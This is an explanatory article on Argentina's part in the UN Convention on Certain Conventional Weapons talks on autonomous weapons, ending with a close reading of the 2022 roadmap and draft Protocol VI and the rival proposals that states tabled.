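# Argentina's push for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in the UN conventional weapons talks

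## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and Argentina's position before 2022

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Since 2014, its member states have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The states agree that the laws of war apply to these weapons but disagree about whether those laws are enough. Many want a new treaty, while Russia, the United States and some others have opposed negotiating one. Argentina first called for a ban in 2016, and in 2022 it proposed a draft CCW protocol with a group of mostly Latin American partners.

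### How the convention makes law

The CCW is a framework treaty, and almost all its rules about particular weapons are in five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war such as unexploded bombs. A state joins by accepting the framework and at least two protocols, and is bound only by the protocols it has accepted. Argentina has told the UN that it is a party to all five.

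Article 8 of the convention sets out how to add a protocol. Any High Contracting Party (a state that has joined the convention) may propose one on a type of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference that every state may attend. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it. Review conferences, which the parties hold about every five years, can also consider proposals. The parties adopted the 1995 ban on blinding lasers at the first one.

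Although a majority could formally start the process, in practice the parties decide by consensus, even on whether to give a working group a mandate to negotiate, so a single objecting state can stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) blames this practice for weak outcomes. Human Rights Watch has a stake in the complaint, since it co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and wants a ban, but there are many examples to support it. In November 2018 Russia blocked a widely supported proposal to keep incendiary weapons as a separate item on the next year's agenda, according to Human Rights Watch's *Standing Firm Against Incendiary Weapons* (2019). The Stockholm research institute SIPRI reported that, at the same meeting, Russia insisted on cutting the next year's talks on autonomous weapons from ten days to seven.

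A state might block a protocol it is free not to join because a treaty can affect outsiders too. A briefing paper by Human Rights Watch (2021) cites the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which the United States never joined, though it has launched only one cluster munition strike since. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests why a military power might prefer that no treaty exist. States that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions, but the biggest military powers may stay away.

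### The weapons and the law that applies to them

One example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone with a warhead inside. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the transmitter and explodes. A person chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. States do not agree that existing weapons like this belong in the talks. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a report from the November 2017 session, Acheson (2017) noted that France and Italy applied the term "autonomous weapons" only to future technology, while Egypt thought it could include existing systems.

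Under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, an attacker must tell combatants from civilians (distinction), must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and must take precautions to spare civilians. Much of the argument in Geneva is about whether applying these rules requires a human. Supporters of a treaty argue that machines cannot make the judgements involved. For instance, a soldier who is trying to surrender is not a lawful target, and recognising surrender can depend on body language and local custom. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, France, Japan, Russia and the United States reply that IHL nowhere explicitly requires a human, and that giving some tasks to machines may even improve compliance.

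Treaty supporters also rely on the Martens Clause, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions restates. It says that people in situations no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that machines that kill without human control violate all three. But states can disagree about what public conscience dictates, which is one reason to want a written rule.

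Argentina did most of its early work on weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Legal review of new weapons* (2016). Article 36 (2016), a British organisation named after the provision, pointed out that no international body oversees the reviews, states need not show them to anyone, and no established international standards exist for carrying them out. In a guide, the ICRC could identify only a limited number of states with any review procedure.

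Most treaty proposals take a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons outright and regulating the rest. The ban usually covers weapons that operate without "meaningful human control", a phrase whose exact meaning is disputed, and often weapons that target people. Regulations might limit how long a weapon can operate or over what area.

### The talks from 2013 to 2021

Autonomous weapons reached the UN's agenda in May 2013, when the Human Rights Council debated a report on lethal autonomous robots. That November the CCW parties agreed to discuss the subject, and they held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 their Fifth Review Conference replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties. Abramson (2017) reported in *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban* that Russia thought formal talks premature but did not block consensus.

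The GGE first met in November 2017. Its job was to explore and agree on possible recommendations about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the official term, but it had no authority to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed giving it that authority in August 2018. Acheson (2018) reported in *Mind the downward spiral* that delegations agreed on only one recommendation at that session, which was to continue the following year with the existing mandate.

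The group produced eleven guiding principles, ten in 2018 and one in 2019. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons. Under the 2019 principle, human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law, but the principle does not specify how much control a person must have. The principles are not binding, and several states considered them insufficient.

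Also in 2019, the parties widened the GGE's task to include the "normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons. The phrase could mean anything from a treaty to a code of conduct.

The pandemic disrupted the talks in 2020. Delegates from 56 parties took part in a session that September, some of them online. Russia stayed away and afterwards insisted that the meeting had no official status. In 2021 the group held twenty days of formal meetings, more than in any earlier year. A majority wanted the group's recommendations to use the term "human control", but Canada, Israel, the United States and others opposed it, so the term was not agreed. At the September 2021 session, by Human Rights Watch's count, at least twenty states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of some 125 mostly developing countries, called for new law. India, Russia and the United States were the most prominent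 opponents of new law.

The Sixth Review Conference met in December 2021 and gave no mandate to negotiate. It renewed the GGE for 2022 and instructed it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group could take into account the example of the Convention's existing protocols and consider "other options related to the normative and operational framework".

Supporters and opponents of a new treaty could both cite this wording. The existing protocols are binding treaties, so a state that wanted another one could now propose a text and present it as a response to the mandate. Opponents could point to the phrases "by consensus" and "other options". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the ideas that delegations then brought to the group, which ranged from a binding instrument under the CCW to no further legal measures.

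### Argentina's record up to 2021

Argentina spoke on the subject from the start. At the Human Rights Council in May 2013, it delivered the Latin American and Caribbean group's statement, which warned that autonomous weapons could encourage reprisals and terrorism. Argentina called for a ban in its own name on 12 December 2016, at the Fifth Review Conference, asking for a "preemptive prohibition of the development of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Panama and Peru made similar calls the same day. *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, lists Argentina seventeenth by date among thirty states that wanted a ban. Campaigners had reason to make the list long, but the date seems secure because Human Rights Watch cites the UN's recording of the speech for Argentina's words.

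In November 2017, Argentina repeated its support for a prohibition and said a majority seemed to favour drafting a legal instrument. It asked for a precise definition of the weapons but thought states should act before resolving every complexity. According to Acheson, it was especially worried about criminal responsibility. Argentina argued that everyone in the chain of command bears some responsibility for a weapon's use, but that a commander may not understand an autonomous weapon's programming well enough to be criminally liable for what it does. If so, responsibility is divided among so many people that nobody is held accountable for a crime.

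The call for a ban came before the work on weapons reviews, but Argentina's 2018 working paper was about something much more modest. "Strengthening of the review mechanisms of a new weapon, means or methods of warfare" (CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.2, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*) compared reviews at the four points that Article 36 mentions: study, development, acquisition and adoption. Argentina was concerned about acquisition, because states that import their weapons mostly review them when they buy, and it thought such reviews lacked the technological and scientific elements that a robust check needs. This matters more for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle, since the buyer may never see how the software selects a target.

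At the opening of the April 2018 session, Argentina also proposed a list of best practices and a political declaration, which would not be legally binding. Pytlak (2018) reported in *One coin, two sides* that Argentina regarded the declaration as a "short-term option". The idea of a declaration came from France and Germany, which considered a ban premature. In the campaigners' *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018) still counted Argentina among 26 states in favour of a ban, but did not name it among the countries that repeated the call that week. When Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed their negotiating mandate in August, Argentina did not co-sponsor it.

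Supporting weapons reviews was awkward for a country that wanted a ban, because Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all opposed a ban, held that national reviews were the best way to deal with autonomous weapons. Pakistan called reviews insufficient. Brazil favoured making them more uniform but said this would not remove the need for a multilateral instrument.

Argentina took a position close to Brazil's in its next paper, Argentina's *Questionnaire on the Legal Review Mechanisms of New Weapons* (2019) (CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.6). It wanted "some standardization" of reviews and proposed, as a first step, a compendium of good national practices for states that buy weapons. To gather the material, it invited every state to describe its own system. The questions for states that already had one included:

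- what kind of legal instrument set the system up, and whether it was permanent or served for one weapon at a time;
- at what stage the review begins, and whether it works differently for a purchase than for a weapon under development;
- who takes part, with boxes for technical, military, legal, environmental, health, economic and gender expertise;
- whether the result is binding or only a recommendation, and whether anyone can appeal against it;
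- which rules of IHL the reviewers apply, and whether they consider the Martens Clause and human rights law;
- for purchases, whether the state relies on another country's review, runs its own tests, and has ever rejected a weapon.

States without a formal system got two short questions about whether they had any other way to check a weapon's legality and whether they were setting one up. None of the questions mentions autonomy, so a state could have answered the whole form about non-autonomous weapons such as artillery.

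Argentina justified the questionnaire partly by Article 84 of Additional Protocol I, in which the parties agreed to tell each other about the laws they adopt to apply the Protocol. It also said that the questionnaire complemented every other option before the GGE, including a binding treaty, and that stronger reviews would help states apply whatever measures they later adopted. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it also meant that the questionnaire did nothing to bring a treaty closer.

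In March 2019, according to Human Rights Watch, Argentina told the GGE that people must keep meaningful control over weapons at every stage, from development to use. Argentina was more cautious at the UN General Assembly that October. In the extract that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published, it expressed concern about the weapons and spoke of "prior consensus" and a "preventative perspective".

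By September 2020 Argentina was proposing limits on the weapons themselves. Human Rights Watch (2021), in its survey of that month's session, reported that Argentina wanted to restrict a weapon's capacity for self-learning. Argentina also said that the people who activate and monitor a weapon should know its characteristics precisely, be able to intervene or abort at any point in an operation, and be able to explain its errors afterwards. The point about self-learning fits with Argentina's earlier work, though Argentina may not have drawn the connection. In 2017 the campaign group Mines Action Canada had asked how a legal review could establish that a weapon is lawful if the weapon keeps learning after the review.

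The move to treaty proposals came in 2021, through a group of states. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay submitted a joint paper before the summer, without Argentina. On 3 August, speaking for itself, Argentina supported limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and to objects rather than people. The ICRC was the main advocate of these limits, while France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that they were legally feasible. By September, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine had joined the six in what became known as the Group of 10. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a written contribution from the ten for the September–October session.

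This seems to be the first joint paper on treaty content to carry Argentina's name. The group asked for a new CCW protocol that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons that target people, and those "lacking sufficient predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability". The last item is close to what Argentina had said on its own in 2020 about understanding a weapon and explaining its errors. Human Rights Watch (2016) had asked the CCW for such a protocol, which it called "Protocol VI", five years before the group did.

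Other members usually spoke for the group. Palestine did so in September and Sierra Leone on 2 December, when the group had eleven members. By the end of the year, Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria had also joined, and the group had thirteen members. Argentina drew its partners for the 2022 roadmap and draft protocol from this group.

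## What Argentina and its partners proposed in 2022

Argentina signed four joint papers on autonomous weapons in 2022. Three proposed a binding treaty. The fourth, which had the most support, proposed "rules, limits and other measures" and left open whether these should be binding. Nine delegations signed all four: Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. The other signatories varied by paper.

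| Paper | UN number | Delegations besides the nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written commentary calling for a legally binding instrument | none | Ecuador, Palestine, Peru | 12 |
| Roadmap towards a new protocol | WP.3 | Palestine | 10 |
| General working paper | WP.4 | Austria, Belgium, Chile, Ecuador, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Malta, Mexico, New Zealand, Palestine, Peru, Sri Lanka, Switzerland | 23 |
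| Draft Protocol VI | WP.8 | Ecuador, El Salvador | 11 |

The official versions of the last three papers are dated August, after the GGE's second session of the year ended on 29 July, but the states had circulated the papers earlier. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute, dates the roadmap to March and the draft protocol to July. The written commentary never became an official document. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists it among the year's submissions, but the GGE's own list of documents omits it.

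Early accounts of the draft protocol name fewer than eleven sponsors. Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, counted eight on 25 July, leaving out El Salvador, Guatemala and Kazakhstan. The Philippine Mission in Geneva said in a press release that day, *Philippines, like-minded states propose draft treaty on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), that the Philippines had ten partners, but it named only nine, omitting Guatemala. The group had therefore probably reached eleven by then.

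Nigeria had signed the CCW but not ratified it at the time, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). As a signatory, it could take part in the talks, but it would have had to ratify the convention before it could accept the protocol it was proposing.

It is hard to tell how much of the joint texts Argentina wrote. Its name comes first on every list, but the lists are roughly alphabetical. Uruguay explained the roadmap in March, and the Philippines presented the draft protocol in July. When Argentina spoke for itself that year, it spoke mostly about weapons reviews and the need for binding rules. *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward* (Acheson, 2022) reports that in April Argentina said countries that import weapons are less able to evaluate them than the producers are, and that autonomy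 would make this gap more visible. Argentina expected a treaty with precise clauses on reviews to help standardise them. It also asked for treaty negotiations to start in 2023.

In June 2022 Argentina said that states already agreed on much about human control and differed mainly over whether the rules should be binding, voluntary or part of a political declaration. *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2022) reports Argentina's argument that IHL has no specific provisions to regulate or eventually prohibit weapons with a certain level of autonomy. Argentina had suggested a political declaration as a short-term option in 2018, but by 2022 it wanted a treaty.

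### The roadmap and the paper by 23 delegations

The group tabled the roadmap halfway through the GGE's session of 7–11 March. It had three steps:

1. The GGE would formally recognise the points on which delegations already agreed.
2. It would elaborate these points in its report to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties.
3. It would recommend that the meeting give the next GGE a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument.

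The first step would put delegations' common understandings on record. The Philippines said that there were many of these, but that delegations had been unable to record them in 2021 because some states opposed progress (Acheson, 2022, *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*). Once they were on record, a state would find it harder to argue that the subject was too immature for negotiations.

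The list of common ground in the United Nations' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is mostly cautious, and few delegations would have objected to most of it. According to the list, humans should keep decisions about the use of force and remain accountable for them, and states must review new weapons. Voluntary measures are described as useful but no replacement for international rules, and weapons that cannot be used in accordance with IHL as "de facto already prohibited".

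For the second step, the group supplied an outline for the GGE's report, in which the GGE would recognise that "new legally binding rules and principles are needed". Several states had denied this for years, so a government that opposed a treaty had a reason to object at this step, before anyone asked it for a mandate.

The outline's sponsors also thought that negotiations could start without an exact technical definition, since autonomy is a matter of degree and the technology changes fast. They rejected lethality as a test because it depends on how someone uses a weapon. Their strongest claim, in paragraph 18, was that weapons are outside meaningful human control "by definition" if they select and engage targets with lethal force when the operator has not identified those targets before activation. Anand and Puscas quote a very similar description from a rival paper by the United States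 and five allies, but those states applied it to weapons that they thought states could develop and use with voluntary good practices.

Switzerland read out the general working paper as a joint statement on the last afternoon of the March session, on behalf of a wider group that included Austria, Mexico and New Zealand. In the official version, which the United Nations (2022) published without a title, the 23 delegations expressed "deep disappointment" with the GGE's failure to agree on recommendations in 2021. They warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if it produced a substantive outcome. They wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and to regulate the others, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration of an operation and the area it covers.

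The paper never mentions a protocol or a treaty, which probably helped it attract twice as many delegations as the roadmap. Anand and Puscas still count it among the proposals for new law, and several of its sponsors said elsewhere that they wanted a treaty. The paper also reflects Argentina's older interest in weapons reviews. The 23 delegations saw value in strengthening reviews but said reviews could not deal with all the issues.

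### Scope and definitions in the draft protocol

The draft that followed in July is short. The official text, the United Nations' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), has seven articles on three pages.

Article 1 applies the protocol to "all emerging technologies in the area of autonomous weapon systems". This is the GGE's usual phrase without the word "lethal", so a weapon that only disables vehicles would also count. The word "emerging" is more of a problem because states understand it differently, as Anand and Puscas point out. A government that has owned loitering munitions for years could say they are not emerging technology. Article 1 also protects every state's right to peaceful uses of artificial intelligence.

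Article 2 defines an autonomous weapon system as one with autonomy in its "critical functions of selecting, targeting, and engaging to apply force without human intervention". It also defines meaningful human control as the threshold of human judgement and intervention needed to preserve human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, interact with it where necessary, and deactivate it or abort its operation. In 2020 Argentina had asked on its own for people to be able to intervene or abort at any point.

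The draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force without human intervention, but its definition of human control requires intervention. The drafters probably meant that a person must be able to intervene, even if the weapon does not need it. Otherwise, it might seem that no autonomous weapon could be under human control, and states could not comply with Article 3, which requires them to keep human control over weapons with autonomy. The draft defines the threshold for human control by its purpose, but does not settle how much time an operator needs or whether one person may supervise fifty weapons at once.

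### The ban in Article 3

Article 3 takes the two-tier approach. Its first section bans some autonomous weapons at every stage, from development and production to possession, transfer and use. This list is broader than the one in the paper by the 23 delegations, which included only development, deployment and use. A ban on acquiring and possessing a weapon matters to countries like Argentina that buy much of their equipment abroad.

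The ban has two conditions, which the draft joins with "and". The first is that the weapon's autonomous functions are designed for attacks "outside meaningful human control". The second is that its use does not comply with the principles of IHL or the dictates of public conscience. The draft's examples of the second are weapons that cannot distinguish between civilians, enemy combatants and combatants who are out of action, and weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering.

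Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition, designed to attack soldiers, over a stretch of front line, where it searches for several hours. The software picks each target, and nobody can see the choice or call off the attack. Suppose also that the software reliably recognises civilians, the wounded and people who are surrendering, and attacks only when the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The munition meets the ban's first condition, since no human controls the attack. It does not obviously meet the second, because its use complies with IHL, so the ban, read literally, does not seem to cover it.

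If the text said "or" instead of "and", the ban would cover the munition, because the lack of human control would be enough. Read literally, the ban covers only weapons that lack human control and whose use is already unlawful. It would still add to existing law, which mostly governs use, by also stopping states from making or selling such weapons. But it would not create the rule that treaty supporters wanted most, that a machine may not choose whom to kill even if it chooses accurately.

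The munition arguably meets the second condition, because killing without human control offends the public conscience however accurate the software is. Many of the sponsors believed this. The roadmap describes weapons that select and engage targets without any human control as unlawful, and on that view the word "and" makes no difference, because every uncontrolled weapon meets both conditions. But the states most likely to build the munition disagree. France, Japan, Russia and the United States had argued that IHL does not explicitly require a human, and they could interpret the second condition accordingly.

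The sponsors probably meant the conditions as separate grounds for a ban. In a press release, the Philippine Mission in Geneva described a ban on weapons that humans cannot control and added that it "also covers" weapons that do not comply with IHL. According to Acheson and Pytlak, in June Uruguay had listed the weapons it wanted to prohibit as alternatives, joined by "or". Anand and Puscas also treat the two conditions separately. But the roadmap already had the same "and" in March, so it was not a slip made in July. If the text had become law, governments would have interpreted it first by the ordinary meaning of its words.

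Changing one word to "or" would have left another problem. The roadmap's ban applied to weapons whose use "cannot" comply with IHL, while the draft has "does not". A weapon that cannot comply is unlawful by its nature, but almost any weapon can be used in a way that does not comply. With "or", a state might lose the right to possess an otherwise lawful weapon because someone had misused it. To avoid this, the draft would also have needed "cannot" in place of "does not".

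The second section of Article 3 may cover the munition anyway. It requires each state to adopt measures to ensure that people keep meaningful human control over "any weapon system incorporating autonomy" throughout its life cycle, including by remote deactivation. An army that used the munition as described would break this rule. The rule is weaker than a ban because it does not make the munition illegal to possess or sell, and a state could comply by adding a video link and an abort command. Some treaty supporters would welcome that result because a person could then stop the attack. Others would say that an operator who only watches the software choose is not really in control.

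The equivalent ban in paragraph 21 of the roadmap is looser in one respect, because its first condition concerns attacks outside "a responsible chain of human command and control". The munition might well have such a chain, because an officer launched it on orders and answers for the result, even though nobody chose the individual attacks or could stop them. France and Germany had used similar language in an outline of September 2021, and they were willing to delegate some of the steps before an attack to a machine. The roadmap's sponsors may have adopted the phrase to attract such states, though they also wanted regulations to keep every weapon with autonomy under meaningful human control. By July the group had moved meaningful human control into the ban. That widened the ban, since a weapon can have a responsible chain of command behind it and still lack meaningful human control. But the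 ban still joined its conditions with "and", so on a literal reading it would still not cover the accurate munition.

### Data, the environment, reviews and risk

Article 3 also requires states to keep weapons from depending on data that could entrench or worsen social prejudice, for instance about gender or race. In the roadmap, the group had only asked states to recognise the need to address this. The new version is probably too strict to apply literally, since almost any large set of data about people can perpetuate some bias. States must also ensure that weapon systems do not cause lasting environmental damage. This duty is not limited to autonomous weapons, so it could cover ordinary shells and mines. Its threshold is also much lower than that of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage.

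The last duty is to make national rules for registering, tracking and analysing autonomous weapons, so that the chain of command, developers and manufacturers can all be held accountable. This fits Argentina's 2017 concern about divided responsibility. A good register could show who programmed, approved and launched a weapon, though it would not settle which of them is guilty.

Article 4 requires states to review weapons under development, and also existing weapons when a modification changes their effects or use, "including as a result of self-learning process". At the April meeting Austria had asked whether a weapon that begins to function differently would need a new review. Under the draft, it would if its effects or use changed. But a system that learns continuously may change a little every day, and the draft doesn't specify when the accumulated changes require a new review. In 2020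 Argentina had wanted to restrict self-learning itself.

Article 4 mentions only the development and modification of weapons, which is surprising because Argentina's papers of 2018 and 2019 were mostly about states that buy theirs. Parties to Additional Protocol I must still review the weapons they acquire, but the draft would not have strengthened that duty. It would have helped buyers indirectly by requiring states to be transparent about the development of autonomous weapons and about their own review procedures. States would also have shared good review practices voluntarily, an idea similar to the compendium Argentina proposed in 2019.

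Article 5 would require states to assess and reduce risks throughout a weapon's life cycle, protect the weapon against theft, hacking and false data, and try to keep it away from terrorists. The roadmap had been more concrete, with self-destruct mechanisms and limits on target types, duration and area, none of which appear in the draft. Article 7 would let the parties add a technical annex later, and a Philippine delegate suggested that an annex might also hold voluntary measures.

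### Compliance and what is missing

The drafters took most of Articles 6 and 7 from Amended Protocol II, the CCW's 1996 rules on mines and booby traps. Both texts oblige each state to take "all appropriate steps, including legislative and other measures" against violations by people or on territory under its jurisdiction or control. Under both, the parties are also to consult each other about problems, meet every year and submit annual reports. This was a sensible model, since the parties to the mines protocol had held twenty-three annual conferences by the end of 2021.

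The draft is weaker in some places than Amended Protocol II, the mines protocol it copies from. It leaves out the requirements to impose penal sanctions on people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of the rules, and to have armed forces issue instructions and train their personnel. Its reporting requirement is arguably stronger, because states would have to report on their compliance in general, whereas the mines protocol lists particular subjects such as legislation and mine clearance.

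Neither text provides for verification. Under the draft, no inspector could examine a weapon's software and no body could investigate a complaint, so governments could put whatever they chose in their annual reports. The lack of verification would matter more for autonomous weapons than for mines, because a munition that waits for an operator's approval may look identical from outside to one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second. Verification would be difficult even with inspectors, and the group understandably did not attempt it in three pages.

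The draft's lack of a ban on weapons that target people is harder to explain. The Group of 10, which included Argentina, had asked for one in 2021 (Human Rights Watch, 2021), and Argentina had separately supported limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots repeated its call for such a ban on the day the Philippines presented the draft. The sponsors may have left it out to make the text acceptable to more states. They also dropped their earlier demand to prohibit weapons that are not sufficiently predictable or explainable. A ban on targeting people would have covered the accurate munition whether the text said "and" or "or".

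### The footnote on territorial disputes

The draft's only footnote is to Article 6. It limits the article's effects to the protocol and says that the article has "no legal implications over territorial disputes" and does not change any party's position on sovereignty.

The footnote to the words "jurisdiction or control" protects both sides when two states claim the same territory. The state that controls the territory would have to apply the protocol there, and might later cite its laws and reports as evidence of sovereignty. The other state would not want its acceptance of the protocol to count as agreement with that claim.

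Argentina has an obvious interest in such a clause. It claims the Falkland Islands (which it calls the Malvinas), the United Kingdom governs them, and both countries are parties to the CCW. It is reasonable to suspect that Argentina asked for the footnote, but this is only an inference. Other sponsors also had territorial disputes, including the Philippines in the South China Sea and Guatemala with Belize. The CCW already had a similar clause in Amended Protocol II, under which applying the protocol's rules to a party to a conflict that has not accepted them does not change the legal status of a disputed territory.

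## How the proposals were received and why they did not lead to negotiations, 2022 to 2023

The GGE opened its 2022 session on 7 March, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most delegations began by condemning the invasion. Russia wanted the meeting postponed, partly because sanctions had stopped some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva. It blocked adoption of the agenda, and after two days of argument the chair, Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, made the rest of the week an informal meeting, where the normal rules of procedure did not apply. According to SIPRI, this allowed some discussion of the written proposals, and Russia said little except about Ukraine.

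Delegations therefore first discussed the roadmap by Argentina and its partners in a meeting without official standing. That lack of standing became an issue in July, when the group was writing its report. Acheson (2022), in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*, wrote that Russia wanted the report to mention substantive talks only on 25 and 26 July, and to say that nobody had objected to the informal format in March. Almost every other delegation had objected. The United States suggested saying in the report that Russia had blocked the agenda, but Russia opposed this.

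Acheson campaigns for a ban, but the official report supports much of this account. It dates the adoption of the agenda to 25 July, four and a half months after the session opened. It notes, without giving a reason, that the March meetings were informal. It records discussion of the proposals only on 25 and 26 July, as Russia had wanted.

### Argentina's case in April

Damico also held informal online meetings on two days in April and four in June. Argentina used the April meeting to argue that a treaty would help standardise weapons reviews, which importing states are less able to carry out than producers.

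This was a reply to the opponents of a treaty, who treated national weapons reviews as the final check on which weapons are acceptable. An importer would have to assess software that it did not write and might not be able to inspect. Austria added that reviews would not work properly until states clarified how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and that states would share information only about older systems.

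Argentina's argument is a good criticism of relying on reviews alone, but a treaty would not give importing countries the engineers they lack. The draft protocol that followed in July called for regular "capacity-building activities", but only on reducing risks in the development of autonomous weapons, which would do little for a country that develops none.

### The voluntary principles

The main alternative to a treaty came from Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which proposed principles and good practices that each state would apply through its national system. Their best argument was that the GGE could adopt only what everyone accepted, and a voluntary text had the best chance of adoption that year. Australia called it a "realistic deliverable". The United States argued that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on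 the limits they needed before deciding whether to make them binding. It also cited the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on private military companies, as evidence that voluntary texts can develop IHL. South Korea added that autonomous weapons could reduce human error and so harm fewer civilians.

Treaty supporters replied that the order was wrong. Ireland was willing to work on codes of conduct, but only after states had agreed on a framework of prohibitions and regulations. Palestine said that nobody could identify good practices for a weapon that did not exist yet, and that the practices would come mainly from highly militarised countries. Palestine's first point is weak, since Austria said at the same meeting that states were starting to deploy such weapons. Panama made a better argument, pointing out that the states developing these weapons denied that the weapons existed.

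The Philippines replied that the US-led paper did not have consensus either. According to Acheson, it suggested that the chair "marry" that paper with the roadmap by taking elements from both and stating clearly that a binding instrument was the ultimate goal.

The two papers had enough in common to make a compromise plausible. Anand and Puscas found that both invoked the Martens Clause, regarded human judgement in context as essential, and considered inherently indiscriminate weapons to be prohibited. But the US-led group would have had to accept a treaty as the goal, which it thought premature. Although the offer compromised on almost everything else, the GGE did not take it up.

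### Whether existing law is enough

The United Kingdom also proposed a document explaining how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. Its models included two non-binding texts, the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the San Remo Manual on naval warfare. In April the UK asked treaty supporters what feature of a particular weapon, as opposed to its autonomous function, would automatically make it unlawful.

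New Zealand answered by citing the Claymore, an explosive device that the Mine Ban Treaty allows only when a person sets it off. States had therefore already restricted one way of using a weapon without banning the weapon. The comparison is useful because software can also let the same drone operate in several modes, but it does not fully answer the British question, since states would still have to agree on which modes to forbid.

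Russia went further than the United Kingdom. In July it said that nothing in IHL or the Martens Clause made autonomous weapons so unusual that they needed new restrictions. In March 2023 it argued that states should ban only weapons whose use could never comply with IHL. Many weapons already operated with high levels of autonomy, it said, so autonomous weapons could evidently be lawful in some circumstances. Acheson (2023), in *Taking on the War-Builders*, objected that this standard for a ban is impossibly high. Militaries' existing use of a weapon also does not show that the use is lawful.

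Sri Lanka (2023) argued that if existing law were enough, states would not have needed the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. Palestine argued that almost every delegation wanted weapons to be predictable, explainable and traceable, yet IHL does not require this because its drafters did not have to deal with autonomy. These replies show that new rules can be worthwhile even when general principles already apply. But blinding lasers are a narrow category, and an opponent could still argue that autonomy is too varied to regulate in the same way.

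### The proposals to ban some weapons

China, a group of European states, and Chile and Mexico all took a two-tier approach, but they disagreed greatly about what to ban.

China's paper described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves. China worried that a broader ban would weaken states' legitimate defence and even limit their peaceful use of the technology. When Canada objected that the emphasis on lethality could leave room for non-lethal weapons, China answered that the five characteristics should be judged together.

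China's ban would be very narrow because a weapon would have to meet all five conditions to be prohibited. A state could avoid the ban by fitting a reliable off switch, whatever else the weapon did. The draft protocol created a similar problem by joining two conditions with "and", perhaps by accident, but China defended requiring all five of its conditions together.

Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a two-tier approach. The GGE's final list of documents also names Italy as a sponsor. The first tier would have outlawed lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The sponsors left the legal form open and asked the group to seek consensus on the two tiers first, which was a sensible way to build agreement. But the ban would probably have covered almost nothing, because someone in a chain of command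 normally decides to deploy a weapon. The campaign group Article 36 called the definition "fantastical". The second tier was more useful because it would have required "appropriate human control" over the remaining weapons, but Canada said human control did not always have to mean control in real time.

The text closest to the draft protocol was Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022). It argued that the basic rules of IHL assume a person making value judgements at the moment of attack, and that separate national measures would lead to inconsistent standards. It listed three separate bans, on weapons that:

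- humans cannot control;
- cannot be used in compliance with IHL;
- have effects that people cannot sufficiently predict, understand and explain.

Any one of these would be enough, so the text avoided the problem caused by "and" in the draft protocol. It also used "cannot" where the draft protocol had "does not", a distinction Chile and Mexico had drawn explicitly in April.

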